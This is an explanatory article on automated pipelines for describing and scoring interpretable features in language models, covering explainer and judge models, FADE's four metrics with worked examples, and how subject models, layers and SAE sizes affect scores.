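# Automated pipelines for rating interpretable features in language models: choosing the subject model, the evaluation dataset and the judge model

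## What does an automated feature-rating pipeline do, and what are its parts?

An automated feature-rating pipeline uses a language model to describe in words what some small part of another model responds to, then uses a language model to check that description against text. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into text through long chains of arithmetic. Engineers can read every number in the chain, but nothing shows what each one means, and it is often hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it reached them by a sound method or a biased rule of thumb.

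A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On each token, every unit inside the model has a numerical value called its activation. The basic units are neurons, and researchers say that a neuron fires on a token when its activation there is high. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This often makes it hard to learn what a neuron is for by collecting the texts on which it fires and looking for what they share. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which are too varied for a short phrase to cover.

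The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activity of one part of the model as a sum of many simpler pieces. If x is the activity on a given token, the SAE approximates it as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction in the space of possible activity, and each f is the activation of one SAE unit, or latent. The SAE is trained to make this sum match x closely while keeping almost all the f's at zero. Bricken and colleagues used an SAE to rewrite the activity of 512 neurons in terms of 4,096 latents, and a human annotator found the latents far easier to interpret than the neurons. In its broad sense, "feature" means any single measurable quantity inside a model, whether neuron or latent, whose meaning someone is trying to state.

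Reading through features by hand is feasible only for small samples. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, one author scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons, which the paper calls labor-intensive. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Roughly 65 percent of those never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, but at a minute each, the remaining nearly 12 million would still take one person working full time about a century. Most SAEs are smaller. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical size at 16,384 to 262,144 features and notes that studies with manual inspection usually stop at around a hundred. Using language models is much cheaper, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo,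 Mallen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its setup could write descriptions for a million features for $200.

Automated rating began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write and score a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly; a little over a thousand scored at least 0.8. Later in 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* extended the work to SAEs, and in 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. The same year, the research group EleutherAI released the open-source pipeline that Paulo and colleagues describe, with several tests that need less compute. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) then replaced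 the single score with four, each sensitive to a different way a description can fail. By 2026, papers on SAEs routinely used such pipelines as a check, but the scores had also been questioned. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of their variance to pipeline choices, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that rules that don't use the description can outscore language-model judges.

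### One feature, from text to rating

FADE includes an example in which the process goes wrong. Feature 128 fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having ten wins under one's belt, but its description was simply "belt".

Puri and colleagues built their own pipeline to produce such descriptions. They ran about 89 million sentences through the subject model, the model whose features are under study, and recorded each feature's highest activation on any token in each sentence. The sentences came from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, research papers, books and code. For each feature, they kept the thousand sentences with the highest values, drew 5, 15 or 50 of these at random, depending on the run, and marked the tokens on which the feature fired. They then gave the marked sentences to a second language model, the explainer, and told it to name in very few words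 what the marked tokens had in common, or to answer that it had found no concept if the sentences had no common theme.

The instruction also told the explainer to concentrate on the marked tokens and ignore the wider sentence unless absolutely necessary. This makes "belt" an easy mistake, because the marked token is presumably "belt" nearly every time and the words that make it an idiom are just outside the brackets.

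Next, a judge model tests the description on other sentences. Puri and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o mini, a cheap commercial model from OpenAI. For each feature they drew 500 sentences, 50 from those with the strongest activations and 450 from lower in the range. The judge rated whether each sentence expressed the description not at all, partially or clearly, and the researchers used a formula to compare these ratings with the activations. Separately, the judge wrote new sentences from the description, and the researchers ran them through the subject model to see whether the feature activated. Descriptions that had done reasonably well up to that point got a third check, in which the researchers turned the feature's activation up or down while the subject model was writing and the judge looked for the concept in the output.

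The description "belt" did well on the natural sentences and badly on the invented ones. The sentences on which the feature fires most strongly contain the word "belt", so the judge's ratings agreed with the activations, and a few hundred other sentences are unlikely to include many leather belts or seat belts that would expose the error. But a model asked to write sentences about belts has no particular reason to use the idiom. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features like this, with descriptions that are close to the right concept but too loose to produce text that makes the feature fire.

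### Writing a description and rating it

The explainer turns a feature's activations into a description. The judge uses that description to guess where the feature should fire, or gives a rating that stands in for such a guess. The two jobs are easy to confuse because a language model does both and the judge has several names: Bills and colleagues call it a "simulator", Kim and colleagues a "scorer", and FADE an "evaluating LLM". The distinction matters when a score is low, because the explainer may have missed a clear pattern, the feature may not have one, or the judge may have misread a good description. Puri and colleagues show how much the explainer alone can affect a score. With the same judge throughout, the average score for how well descriptions guide the writing of new sentences that activate the feature rose from 0.39 when a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, wrote the descriptions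 to 0.61 when GPT-4o did.

Often the same model writes the descriptions and tests them. GPT-4 did both in 2023, as does a Gemini model in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Kim and colleagues object that this is a closed loop, since language models both produce and certify the explanations, with no known right answer to check against. A partial remedy is to have two models test each other's descriptions, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does with a Qwen model and a Mistral model. This should stop a model from gaining an advantage from its own phrasing. It does less about blind spots that the two models share. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that agreement between explainers may reflect a common bias.

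A pipeline should use different texts for describing a feature and for rating it. Suppose the fifteen sentences about things under people's belts all came from sports reports. An explainer could reasonably answer "sporting records", and a test on the same fifteen sentences would confirm it. The error would show only on new text, such as a sentence about a politician with two terms under her belt. Statisticians hold data back for the same reason. Puri and colleagues took the sentences for their descriptions from the Pile's training portion and the sentences for rating from its test portion. In *C²R* (2026), the explainer works from 15 samples and a separate judge predicts whether the feature will fire on 15 others. Bricken and colleagues also require that the judge see none of the feature's true activations, so that the description is its only information about the feature.

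Fresh text should include examples that activate the neuron weakly as well as strongly. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when one looks only at their strongest examples, and that the other meanings appear at lower activations. If the explainer and the judge both see only top examples, they can therefore agree on a description that is wrong for most of the texts on which the neuron fires. Paulo and colleagues found that showing the explainer top examples produced concise, specific descriptions that missed much of the feature's behavior, while showing it examples spread evenly over all activation levels sometimes produced descriptions too broad to mean anything.

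### FADE's three components

Puri and colleagues reduce the rating side of the pipeline to three components. The subject LLM contains the features. The natural dataset supplies real text. It should ideally be close to the subject model's training data, and it should be large enough to contain every concept in the descriptions. The evaluating LLM, which may be open or closed, replaces a human reader. It rates how strongly a text expresses a concept and writes new texts that express that concept.

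This list leaves out the explainer because FADE tests descriptions from any source. Puri and colleagues could therefore compare their own descriptions with ones from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features, and with crude baselines such as a list of the ten words that a feature most promotes in the output. Their main experiments used two small open models as subjects, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with SAEs for the Gemma model. Each experiment tested a thousand randomly chosen features from a single layer.

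### Four assumptions, and where they give way

Using ratings of text to represent a feature's meaning requires assumptions about how features and concepts behave. Puri and colleagues list four and concede that they "will not always hold".

Pipelines such as FADE treat a concept as either present in a text or absent, but many texts express a concept only partially. In one large set of ratings, GPT-4o found 19,716 texts that clearly expressed the concept and 24,766 that partially expressed it. FADE discards the partial cases before scoring, so it loses more than half of the texts with any trace of the concept. The discarded texts may be the interesting ones. For example, the best-known feature of Claude 3 Sonnet fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. A yes-or-no scheme can't classify a text about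 one of these weaker matches well. The rubric in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has four grades, from irrelevant to a clean match, but this mostly postpones the problem.

A concept should also be rare, because FADE uses ordinary sentences as its sample of text without the concept, but not so rare that a large dataset lacks examples. Some features respond to text that is too common. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features in one SAE that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. If the description of such a feature leaves out the context, a large share of ordinary sentences count as examples. Other features fire too rarely. When Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of web text, in short passages, through a model with a large SAE, 15 percent of the features in an average layer never fired, which left nothing for an explainer to describe or a judge to rate.

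The third assumption is that a feature fires much more strongly on text with its concept than on text without it. Puri and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it suits SAE features better than neurons because an SAE feature's activation is zero on most text. They allow a feature to respond to several unrelated topics as long as the description names them all, but descriptions are short and tend to name one. For example, the description of feature 7657 captures its main concept, but the feature also fires strongly on other things, so its score for exclusiveness is low. The low score is correct because the description is incomplete, but it does not show that the concept the explainer named is wrong.

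Finally, FADE assumes that a feature affects what the model writes, so that changing its activation changes the output in a predictable direction. This effect can be large. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. On FADE's causal score, which runs from 0 to 1, the neurons of Gemma-2-2b averaged only 0.009 to 0.025 depending on the layer, compared with roughly 0.17 for SAE features. Single neurons may hardly steer the model, or the descriptions may miss what they do, and the score does not distinguish between these explanations. It also counts only increases in a concept, so it misses the effect of neurons that suppress one. Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues report one that makes the model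 produce words related to reputation but whose activating text has no simple description.

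## How do a judge's ratings become a score?

A judge model answers in text, with a list of predicted numbers, a yes or no, or a grade for each passage. A scoring formula measures how well these answers agree with the feature's activations, which are numbers attached to tokens. Formulas differ in what they measure, so a description can score well on one and badly on another, even with the same feature, texts and judge.

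### Predicting the activation on every token

Simulation, the test that Bills and colleagues used on GPT-2, asks the most of the judge. The judge reads the description and a passage and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the true activations:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here pᵢ is the prediction for token i, aᵢ is the true activation there, and p̄ and ā are the averages over all tokens. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. It doesn't depend on units, so the judge can predict on a scale from 0 to 10 without knowing the range of the feature's activations.

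For example, suppose the feature for "under someone's belt" has activations of 0, 0, 2, 0 and 8 on the words "ten wins under her belt". A judge working from the description "belt" predicts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The correlation is 0.97, because large values affect it most and the judge's one high prediction is on the word with the highest activation. If we add the words "he bought a leather belt", where the feature stays at zero but the judge again predicts 10 for the last word, the correlation over all ten words falls to 0.62, even though the description and the judge are the same.

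Researchers usually mix the passages that activate the feature most with passages drawn at random. Paulo and colleagues point out that this gives the top passages more weight than they have in ordinary text. Researchers accept this bias because simulation takes a lot of compute, which keeps samples small. A small random sample would contain few or no activations, so the score would vary widely from one sample to the next.

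### Yes-or-no tests

For SAE features, Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting exact values is mostly unnecessary. They estimate that such a feature is active in less than 0.01 percent of contexts. A predictor that identified only when the feature was active, and output its average active value each time, would capture most of the variation. They therefore treat a description as a classifier that should separate text that activates the feature from text that does not.

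Their simplest test of this kind is detection. The judge reads the description and several passages and answers whether the feature fires anywhere in each passage, without having to find the token. One short answer per passage takes little compute, so the test can include many weakly activating passages as well as strong ones. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) turns the answers into a score with balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating passages that the judge accepts and the share of other passages that it rejects. A judge that answers yes for every passage scores 0.5.

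Fuzzing works the same way but at the level of tokens. Each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places. To make the wrong examples, Boggust and colleagues copy the pattern of marks from an activating passage onto random passages, so the judge can't identify them by the number of marks. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing correlates with simulation more closely than their other tests do, which makes sense if simulating a sparse feature mostly means finding its nonzero tokens.

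Using both tests can show whether a description gets the token right but the context wrong. For example, a feature might fire on "the" only in legal documents but be described as "the word 'the'". In detection, the judge would accept nearly every English passage and score close to 0.5. In fuzzing, it could reject most of the incorrectly marked examples because the marks fall on words other than "the".

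Two other tests from the same paper give each passage a number instead of a yes or no. Surprisal scoring measures how much more probability a language model assigns to a passage when it follows the description than when it follows a fixed dummy description. Embedding scoring uses a small model to convert the description and each passage into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are. It is the fastest of the tests with a 400-million-parameter model, and using a 7-billion-parameter model did not improve the scores much. Surprisal scores agreed least with the others, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to a setup that still needs work.

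The score for both tests is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Grades of 0, 1 and 2

FADE turns this comparison around. The judge's ratings divide the texts into two groups, and the feature's activations supply the numbers to compare.

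The judge grades text 0 for no sign of the concept, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a clear expression. Puri and colleagues describe FADE's approach as similar to the one in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where Claude 3 Opus graded roughly a thousand activations per feature. Unlike FADE, that study plotted how often each grade occurred at each level of activation instead of reducing the grades to one number. It also graded only text on which the feature fired, which can show that the concept is present when the feature fires but not how often the feature fails to fire when the concept is present. FADE's judge also rates text on which the feature does not fire.

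Discarding the texts graded 1 removes the grade on which judges agree least. Some partial matches remain in the test as examples without the concept, however, because the judge is instructed to choose the lower grade when in doubt and so gives them a 0 instead of a 1. If the feature fires on these texts, its scores go down.

The judge rates 500 sentences. These are the top 50 by activation and 450 others, drawn in equal numbers from four bands of activation: the lowest half of the dataset, the next quarter, the next fifth, and the top 5 percent. If fewer than 15 of the 500 express the concept, the researchers draw another 500 in the same way.

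This sampling works better for neurons, which usually have some activation on most text, than for rare SAE features. A feature that fires on one sentence in ten thousand would be active on about 540 of the evaluation dataset's roughly 5.4 million sentences. The sample takes the 50 strongest. The other 490 are in the top band, but that band holds about 270,000 sentences, so 112 random draws from it would usually miss them all. The judge would then get only the strongest examples and text where the feature is inactive, without the weaker activations that can reveal the feature's other meanings.

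### Clarity and responsiveness: the Gini coefficient

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, which Puri and colleagues call the absolute Gini coefficient:

G = |2 × W / (C × N) − 1|

C is the number of texts with the concept, and N is the number without it. W is the number of pairs, one text from each group, in which the text with the concept has the higher activation. The fraction W / (C × N) is the AUROC, and the rest of the formula rescales it so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 1.

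Responsiveness compares natural texts that the judge rated as containing the concept with those it rated as lacking it. The score is high if the feature fires more strongly where the concept is present. Clarity compares sentences that the judge writes from the description with the whole evaluation dataset. The researchers did not ask the judge to write sentences without the concept, which they liken to telling someone not to think about pink elephants. A few natural sentences will contain the concept by accident, but this hardly affects a comparison with millions.

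For example, suppose three texts with the concept have activations of 5, 3 and 1, and four texts without it have activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0. Pairing each text that has the concept with each text that doesn't gives twelve pairs. The activation of 5 is higher than all four activations in the second group, and the activations of 3 and 1 are each higher than three of them, so W is 10. The fraction is 10/12, or 0.83, and G is 0.67.

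Puri and colleagues take the absolute value because some neurons' activations fall when their concept appears, and they want to count these neurons as responding to it. A description unrelated to the neuron should win about half the pairs and score zero, but by chance it will win slightly more or fewer, and the absolute value makes the score positive either way. With 15 concept texts, 485 others and few tied activations, such a description would average about 0.12.

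Ties between activations cause a more serious problem, because the printed formula counts a pair only if the activation is strictly higher on the concept text. A feature that never fires therefore gets a perfect score, since W is 0 and G is |0 − 1| = 1. The standard AUROC counts a tie as half a win, which would give this feature the correct score of 0. The published results suggest that Puri and colleagues did something similar in their own calculations. Under the printed formula, invented sentences that fail to activate an SAE feature would tie with natural sentences that also fail to activate it, and these ties would push clarity toward 1, yet features with loose descriptions such as "belt" scored low. Anyone who implements FADE from the paper alone needs to add a rule for ties.

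### Purity: average precision

Purity uses the same rated texts as responsiveness but gives much more weight to what happens at the top of the activation range. Its formula is average precision:

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

To calculate it, the pipeline sorts the texts by activation and lowers a threshold from the top. At each threshold j, the precision pⱼ is the share of texts above the threshold that have the concept, and the recall rⱼ is the share of all texts with the concept that are above the threshold. Recall rises only when the threshold passes a text with the concept, so the formula amounts to averaging the precision at those points.

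In the example, the ratings from highest to lowest are 5 (concept), 4 (no concept), 3 (concept) and 1 (concept). Precision is 1/1 at the first concept text, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so the average is 0.81.

Suppose we keep the same three concept texts but use ten times as many texts without the concept, in the same proportions, with ten at 4 and thirty at 0. The concept texts rank higher in 100 of 120 pairs, so the Gini coefficient is still 0.67. But ten texts without the concept now come before the second concept text. The precisions are 1/1, 2/12 and 3/13, and average precision falls to 0.47. This drop comes only from the change in the mix of texts, since the feature behaves exactly as before on both kinds.

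Purity is hard to compare between descriptions because descriptions of common concepts have an advantage over descriptions of rare ones. In a large sample, a feature unrelated to the concept has an average precision about equal to the share of texts that express it. Purity therefore starts from about 0.5 if the judge finds the concept in half the texts, but from about 0.02 if it finds the concept in one text in fifty.

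This sensitivity also makes purity useful for finding features with several meanings. Suppose ten texts express the concept and activate the feature moderately, while ten of the 490 other texts activate it more strongly. The Gini coefficient is 0.96, because the concept texts still activate the feature more than the remaining 480 do, so the description would look nearly perfect if we measured only responsiveness. Average precision is only 0.33, because the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly all lack the concept.

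### Faithfulness: steering the output

For the fourth score, faithfulness, the researchers change the feature's activation while the subject model writes and measure how much more often the concept appears:

F = max(max(R) − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of outputs that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and max(R) is the highest share at any setting. The score is the gain, max(R) − R₀, divided by the largest possible gain, 1 − R₀. If the concept appears in 10 percent of outputs with the feature at zero and in 40 percent at the best setting, the score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33.

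Puri and colleagues had the subject model continue each of 50 natural sentences for 30 tokens, with multipliers of −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50. For neurons, they multiplied the natural activation. SAE features are usually at zero, where multiplication has no effect, so for these they multiplied the highest activation in the dataset. They ran the test only on features that scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness.

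Taking the best of several settings can make random variation look like an effect. Suppose the concept appears in 1 percent of continuations at every multiplier, and outputs vary independently between settings. The best of the six nonzero settings would still beat the zero setting by about two percentage points on average, for a score of about 0.02. The averages for Gemma's neurons are about this size, so they are weak evidence that the neurons steered anything. The average for SAE features is much too large to explain this way.

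Damaged text can also receive a high score. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not check whether the steered output is still grammatical and meaningful. Setting a feature to fifty times its highest natural activation might make the model repeat a single word, and a judge could count the repetition as a clear expression of the concept.

Paulo and colleagues control more carefully for steering strength in their own test, intervention scoring. They measure how much more probability a judge model assigns to the description after steered text than after normal text. They also measure how far steering shifts the subject model's next-token probabilities, and they compare features only at equal strength, because strong enough steering makes any feature's effect easy to describe. FADE takes the best result from any multiplier, so it gives the same score to a feature that works at a low multiplier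 and one that works only at an extreme multiplier.

Even a formula that counted decreases would have trouble with features that suppress a concept, because most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so there is little to suppress. A negative multiplier might make a suppressing neuron promote the concept instead, which would reveal some of these cases. Puri and colleagues still consider the score poorly suited to inhibitory neurons.

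### What a pattern of scores suggests

The advantage of separate scores is that different faults lower different ones. Puri and colleagues illustrate this with four features:

| Feature | What is wrong | Scores that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | The description "belt" is too loose for the expression "under someone's belt" | Clarity |
| 1776 | The feature fires strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words | Clarity and purity |
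| 7657 | The description gives the main concept, but the feature has others | Purity |
| 10647 | The description is too broad | Responsiveness and purity |

Clarity falls for feature 1776 because the unrelated words are common. The natural sentences in the comparison also contain these words and activate the feature, so invented sentences with "each" do not stand out. For feature 10647, the judge presumably finds the broad concept in many natural sentences that do not activate the feature.

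Feature 475 shows the same pattern as feature 128. Its description is "Frequent presence of token 'self' indicating object oriented programming concept". Its responsiveness is 0.93 and its purity is 0.81, but its clarity is low. The feature fires on only some instances of "self", and the description omits what distinguishes them, so a judge writing new code has no basis for choosing which kind to use.

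When faithfulness is low because the description covers only the feature's input, a different description can raise it. On one set of SAE features, Puri and colleagues' descriptions averaged 0.57 for clarity and 0.21 for faithfulness. When they replaced each description with the ten words the feature most promotes in the output, clarity fell to 0.38 and faithfulness rose to 0.29. For example, feature 1139 fires most on the phrase "into trouble" and makes the model write words related to trouble. A description that mentions both "into" and "trouble" is better for producing text that activates the feature, but "trouble" alone better matches what the feature makes the model write.

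### FADE compared with simulation

Puri and colleagues also tested whether descriptions with high simulation scores also score well on FADE. They used descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that the research organization Transluce had published in 2024 along with simulation scores. The 10 percent of descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than the full sample in clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse in purity.

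This result makes sense because a description that names only one of a neuron's meanings can still predict the largest activations in a small set of passages, and so get a high correlation. Omitting the other meanings lowers the score only if the test passages include them. Transluce had also trained its explainer on descriptions that did well in simulation, and Puri and colleagues suspect that this led the explainer to favor clarity at the expense of the other scores.

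Neuron 5183 is an example of this disagreement. Transluce's description, which refers to names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna", received a simulation score of 0.77. On FADE, it scored well on clarity and responsiveness but near zero on purity, because the neuron also fires on the word "is" in certain contexts and on some patterns in code. Puri and colleagues' own pipeline described the neuron as responding to the word "is". That description scored lower on clarity and responsiveness but much higher on purity, and they argue that it is more accurate.

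The purity scores overstate the case for their description. Each description names only one of the neuron's meanings. The word "is" appears in a large share of English sentences, while names like "Bryson" are rare, so the description with "is" would have had higher purity even if the neuron had responded to neither. This difference in frequency must account for some of the gap in purity, but the published scores do not show how much.

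The broader comparison also favors the FADE team, which used FADE to refine the prompts for its descriptions. Transluce had likewise refined its explainer with simulation, and each set of descriptions did well on the measure used to refine it. The two groups also used different text. None of this explains why purity fell among the Transluce descriptions with the best simulation scores, since that comparison involves only Transluce's descriptions. This drop supports the narrower conclusion that simulation can miss a neuron's other meanings.

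### How later papers use the scores

Two papers from October 2025 adopted FADE's scores. Boggust and colleagues used them to test a formal notation for describing features, in which a feature that fires on the word "on" has the description [:symbol on:], and other codes stand for word families, categories and contexts. To see whether these descriptions were as accurate as ordinary sentences, they scored both with detection, fuzzing and all four parts of FADE, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. On clarity, the notation was at least as good as ordinary language, within a margin of 5 percent, for all three sets of SAE features. Its descriptions were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 for one of the standard methods.

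They group the scores by the kind of error each exposes. Clarity tests whether text that fits the description activates the feature, so an overly broad description should score low. Detection, fuzzing, responsiveness and purity test whether text that activates the feature fits the description, so an overly narrow description should score low. This grouping helps explain why purity is low for a feature with several meanings. Low purity can be read as the feature firing on the wrong things, or as the description leaving out some of the feature's behavior.

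The grouping fits less well with FADE's examples. Boggust and colleagues expect a slightly broad description to do well on responsiveness and purity, while Puri and colleagues report that the broad description of feature 10647 did badly on both. The degree of breadth and the choice of text probably both matter. Boggust and colleagues use 50 activating passages and 50 random ones, each 32 tokens long. With so few random passages, a moderately broad description may match few texts on which the feature is inactive. FADE's 450 sentences from the lower range allow many more such matches.

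The change also affects the scale of purity. If a description is accurate, the judge should find the concept in about half of Boggust and colleagues' passages, so purity has a much higher starting point than in the original setup. A purity of 0.7 therefore means different things in the two papers. Their version of faithfulness also differs, using multipliers of 0, 1, 10 and 100, with no negative values to reverse a suppressing feature, and continuing 10 texts instead of 50. With so few outputs, a single changed rating moves the share by ten percentage points or more. Comparisons within the paper are still fair in the sense that it applies the same test to every method.

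*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applied FADE to transcoders. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few active features out of many, but it imitates the computation of one part of the model, while an SAE reconstructs the activity at a single point. This lets researchers trace connections between features through their weights. The team, which includes several of FADE's authors, used these connections in WeightLens, a method that describes features without an explainer model or a dataset. WeightLens lists tokens that the weights link to a feature and keeps those that activate it when the model reads each one alone.

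Across about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2-2b, these lists generally scored higher than descriptions based on top activating texts in clarity and responsiveness, but lower in purity. One feature from layer 3 shows why. WeightLens found the token "receptor", which activates the feature. The feature also fires on code that draws plots, but words such as "plots" do not activate it on their own, so the method dropped them. Sentences about receptors are easy to write and activate the feature, which helps clarity, but the description omits the plotting code, which lowers purity.

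Faithfulness was low for every method in nearly all layers, though it improved somewhat toward the end of the model. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to transcoders themselves, because good and bad descriptions both scored low. Each feature contributes little to the model's running state, and other features often contribute something similar, so changing one feature rarely changes the text much. They suggest steering groups of related features together, which would test whether a description fits the group's combined effect even when no single feature can change the output.

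## How is the subject model chosen, and what does that choice limit?

Researchers can rate features only in a model whose internal activity, or activations, they can read. This rules out most commercial models for anyone outside the companies that built them, because services such as OpenAI's return text but not activations. A university team can use GPT-4o as the judge in its pipeline but not as the subject. The usual subjects are therefore smaller models with published weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

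### What a subject model must offer

The researcher must be able to record the subject model's activations on chosen text. Steering tests, such as FADE's faithfulness score, also require changing those activations while the model runs. Published weights allow both. Puri and colleagues designed FADE to work with most models in Hugging Face Transformers, a software library, and with any SAE that has basic steering functions.

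Every model has neurons, but SAEs have to be trained separately. Training one is practical for a single layer of a small model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2b and 131,072 on Llama-3-8B, and each took about 12 hours on one data-center GPU. At that rate, training one SAE for each of Gemma-2-2b's 26 layers would take 13 days. Most teams download SAEs instead, which limits them to models with a published set.

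Cost also limits how many features a study can rate. At $1 per GPU hour, Puri and colleagues estimate that running the subject model cost about $25 to $36 per thousand features, partly because the setup was inefficient. Using the judge to write and rate sentences cost only about $4 per thousand. At $25 per thousand, rating all 239,616 neurons in Gemma-2-2b would take about $6,000 of GPU time, and a larger subject model would cost more.

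Neurons are cheaper to describe than SAE features, because one pass over the text can record every neuron in the model. Finding the sentences that most activate each feature cost $0.77 per thousand neurons in Gemma-2-2b, compared with $31.98 per thousand features for an SAE with 16,384 features. The SAE cost was higher because the team's code handled SAEs one layer at a time.

### Which models researchers use

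Commonly used open models have different advantages. OpenAI's GPT-2 is small and takes little compute to run. Pythia, a family of models from EleutherAI, comes in many sizes and includes copies saved before training began. Gemma 2 has Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs from its developer, Google DeepMind. Researchers using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can compare their neuron descriptions with Transluce's. Apertus, a Swiss model from 2025, has public training data, which makes it easier to find suitable test text.

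These advantages tend to keep older models in use. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues still chose Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B, both from 2024. Using familiar models makes results easier to compare, but the results may not hold for newer and much larger models. Google DeepMind has released Gemma Scope 2, which provides SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models.

AI companies can also study their own closed models. Anthropic did so with Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Such studies cover models that the public uses, but outside researchers can't rerun them on the same features.

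### Neurons, layers and SAE sizes

Scores vary a great deal within a single subject model. Puri and colleagues found these averages for Gemma-2-2b, with their own descriptions and the same judge throughout:

| Features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, layer 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.009 |
| Neurons, layer 12 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.016 |
| Neurons, layer 20 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.011 |
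| Neurons, layer 25 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.025 |
| 16K SAE, layer 20 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 65K SAE, layer 20 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

At layer 20, the features of the 16K SAE score higher than neurons on responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. They score lower on clarity because sentences written from loose descriptions, such as "belt", often leave an SAE feature at zero but can still raise a neuron's activation. Whether SAE features are "more interpretable" than neurons therefore depends partly on which score is used.

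Neurons score lowest in layer 12 on every measure except faithfulness. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 of that layer's neurons by hand and found that many responded to several unrelated things. They also note that Transluce found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The high scores at layer 20 are harder to interpret, because the team had tuned its method for writing descriptions on that layer. Some of layer 20's lead may come from prompts that suit it better than the other layers. But tuning can't explain why layer 12 did worse than layers 3 and 25, since the team didn't tune on any of those three. The team tested only four of the 26 layers, so it is unclear how far the weak region extends.

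The larger SAE, with 65,536 features, scored lower than the smaller one on all four measures. Neuronpedia's descriptions show the same pattern, with clarity falling from 0.43 for the 16K SAE to 0.29 for the 65K SAE. The differences in faithfulness are too small to mean much. Neuronpedia's descriptions for the 16K SAE averaged 0.17 for faithfulness in one of Puri and colleagues' comparisons and 0.21 in another, even though the averages for the other three measures were identical.

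Puri and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs are harder to describe because they divide concepts more finely. For example, a small SAE might have one feature for the word "make", while a larger one has separate features for "make sure", "make money" and "make up". The description "the word 'make'" would fit the first feature but be too broad for the others. Feature 653's description, "Word 'make' in different forms, expressions and concepts", is too broad in the same way, because the feature fires on a particular token in a specific context.

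The SAEs' statistics are consistent with this explanation. On an average token, about 71 features are active in the 16K SAE and 114 in the 65K SAE, so the average feature fires on about one token in 230 in the smaller SAE and one in 575 in the larger. A sentence written from a slightly inaccurate description is more likely to fail to activate a rarer feature.

Part of the gap also arises because some features in the 65K SAE respond to things such as line breaks, which the team had removed when it split its text into sentences. The explainer had only irrelevant sentences, so it produced wrong descriptions. These failures lower the larger SAE's average, but they are not evidence that its features are intrinsically hard to describe.

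### Using a base model's SAE on a chat model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and hold conversations, which is called post-training. Researchers often apply an SAE trained on the base model to the finished chat model. This saves them from training another SAE and lets them compare the two models feature by feature.

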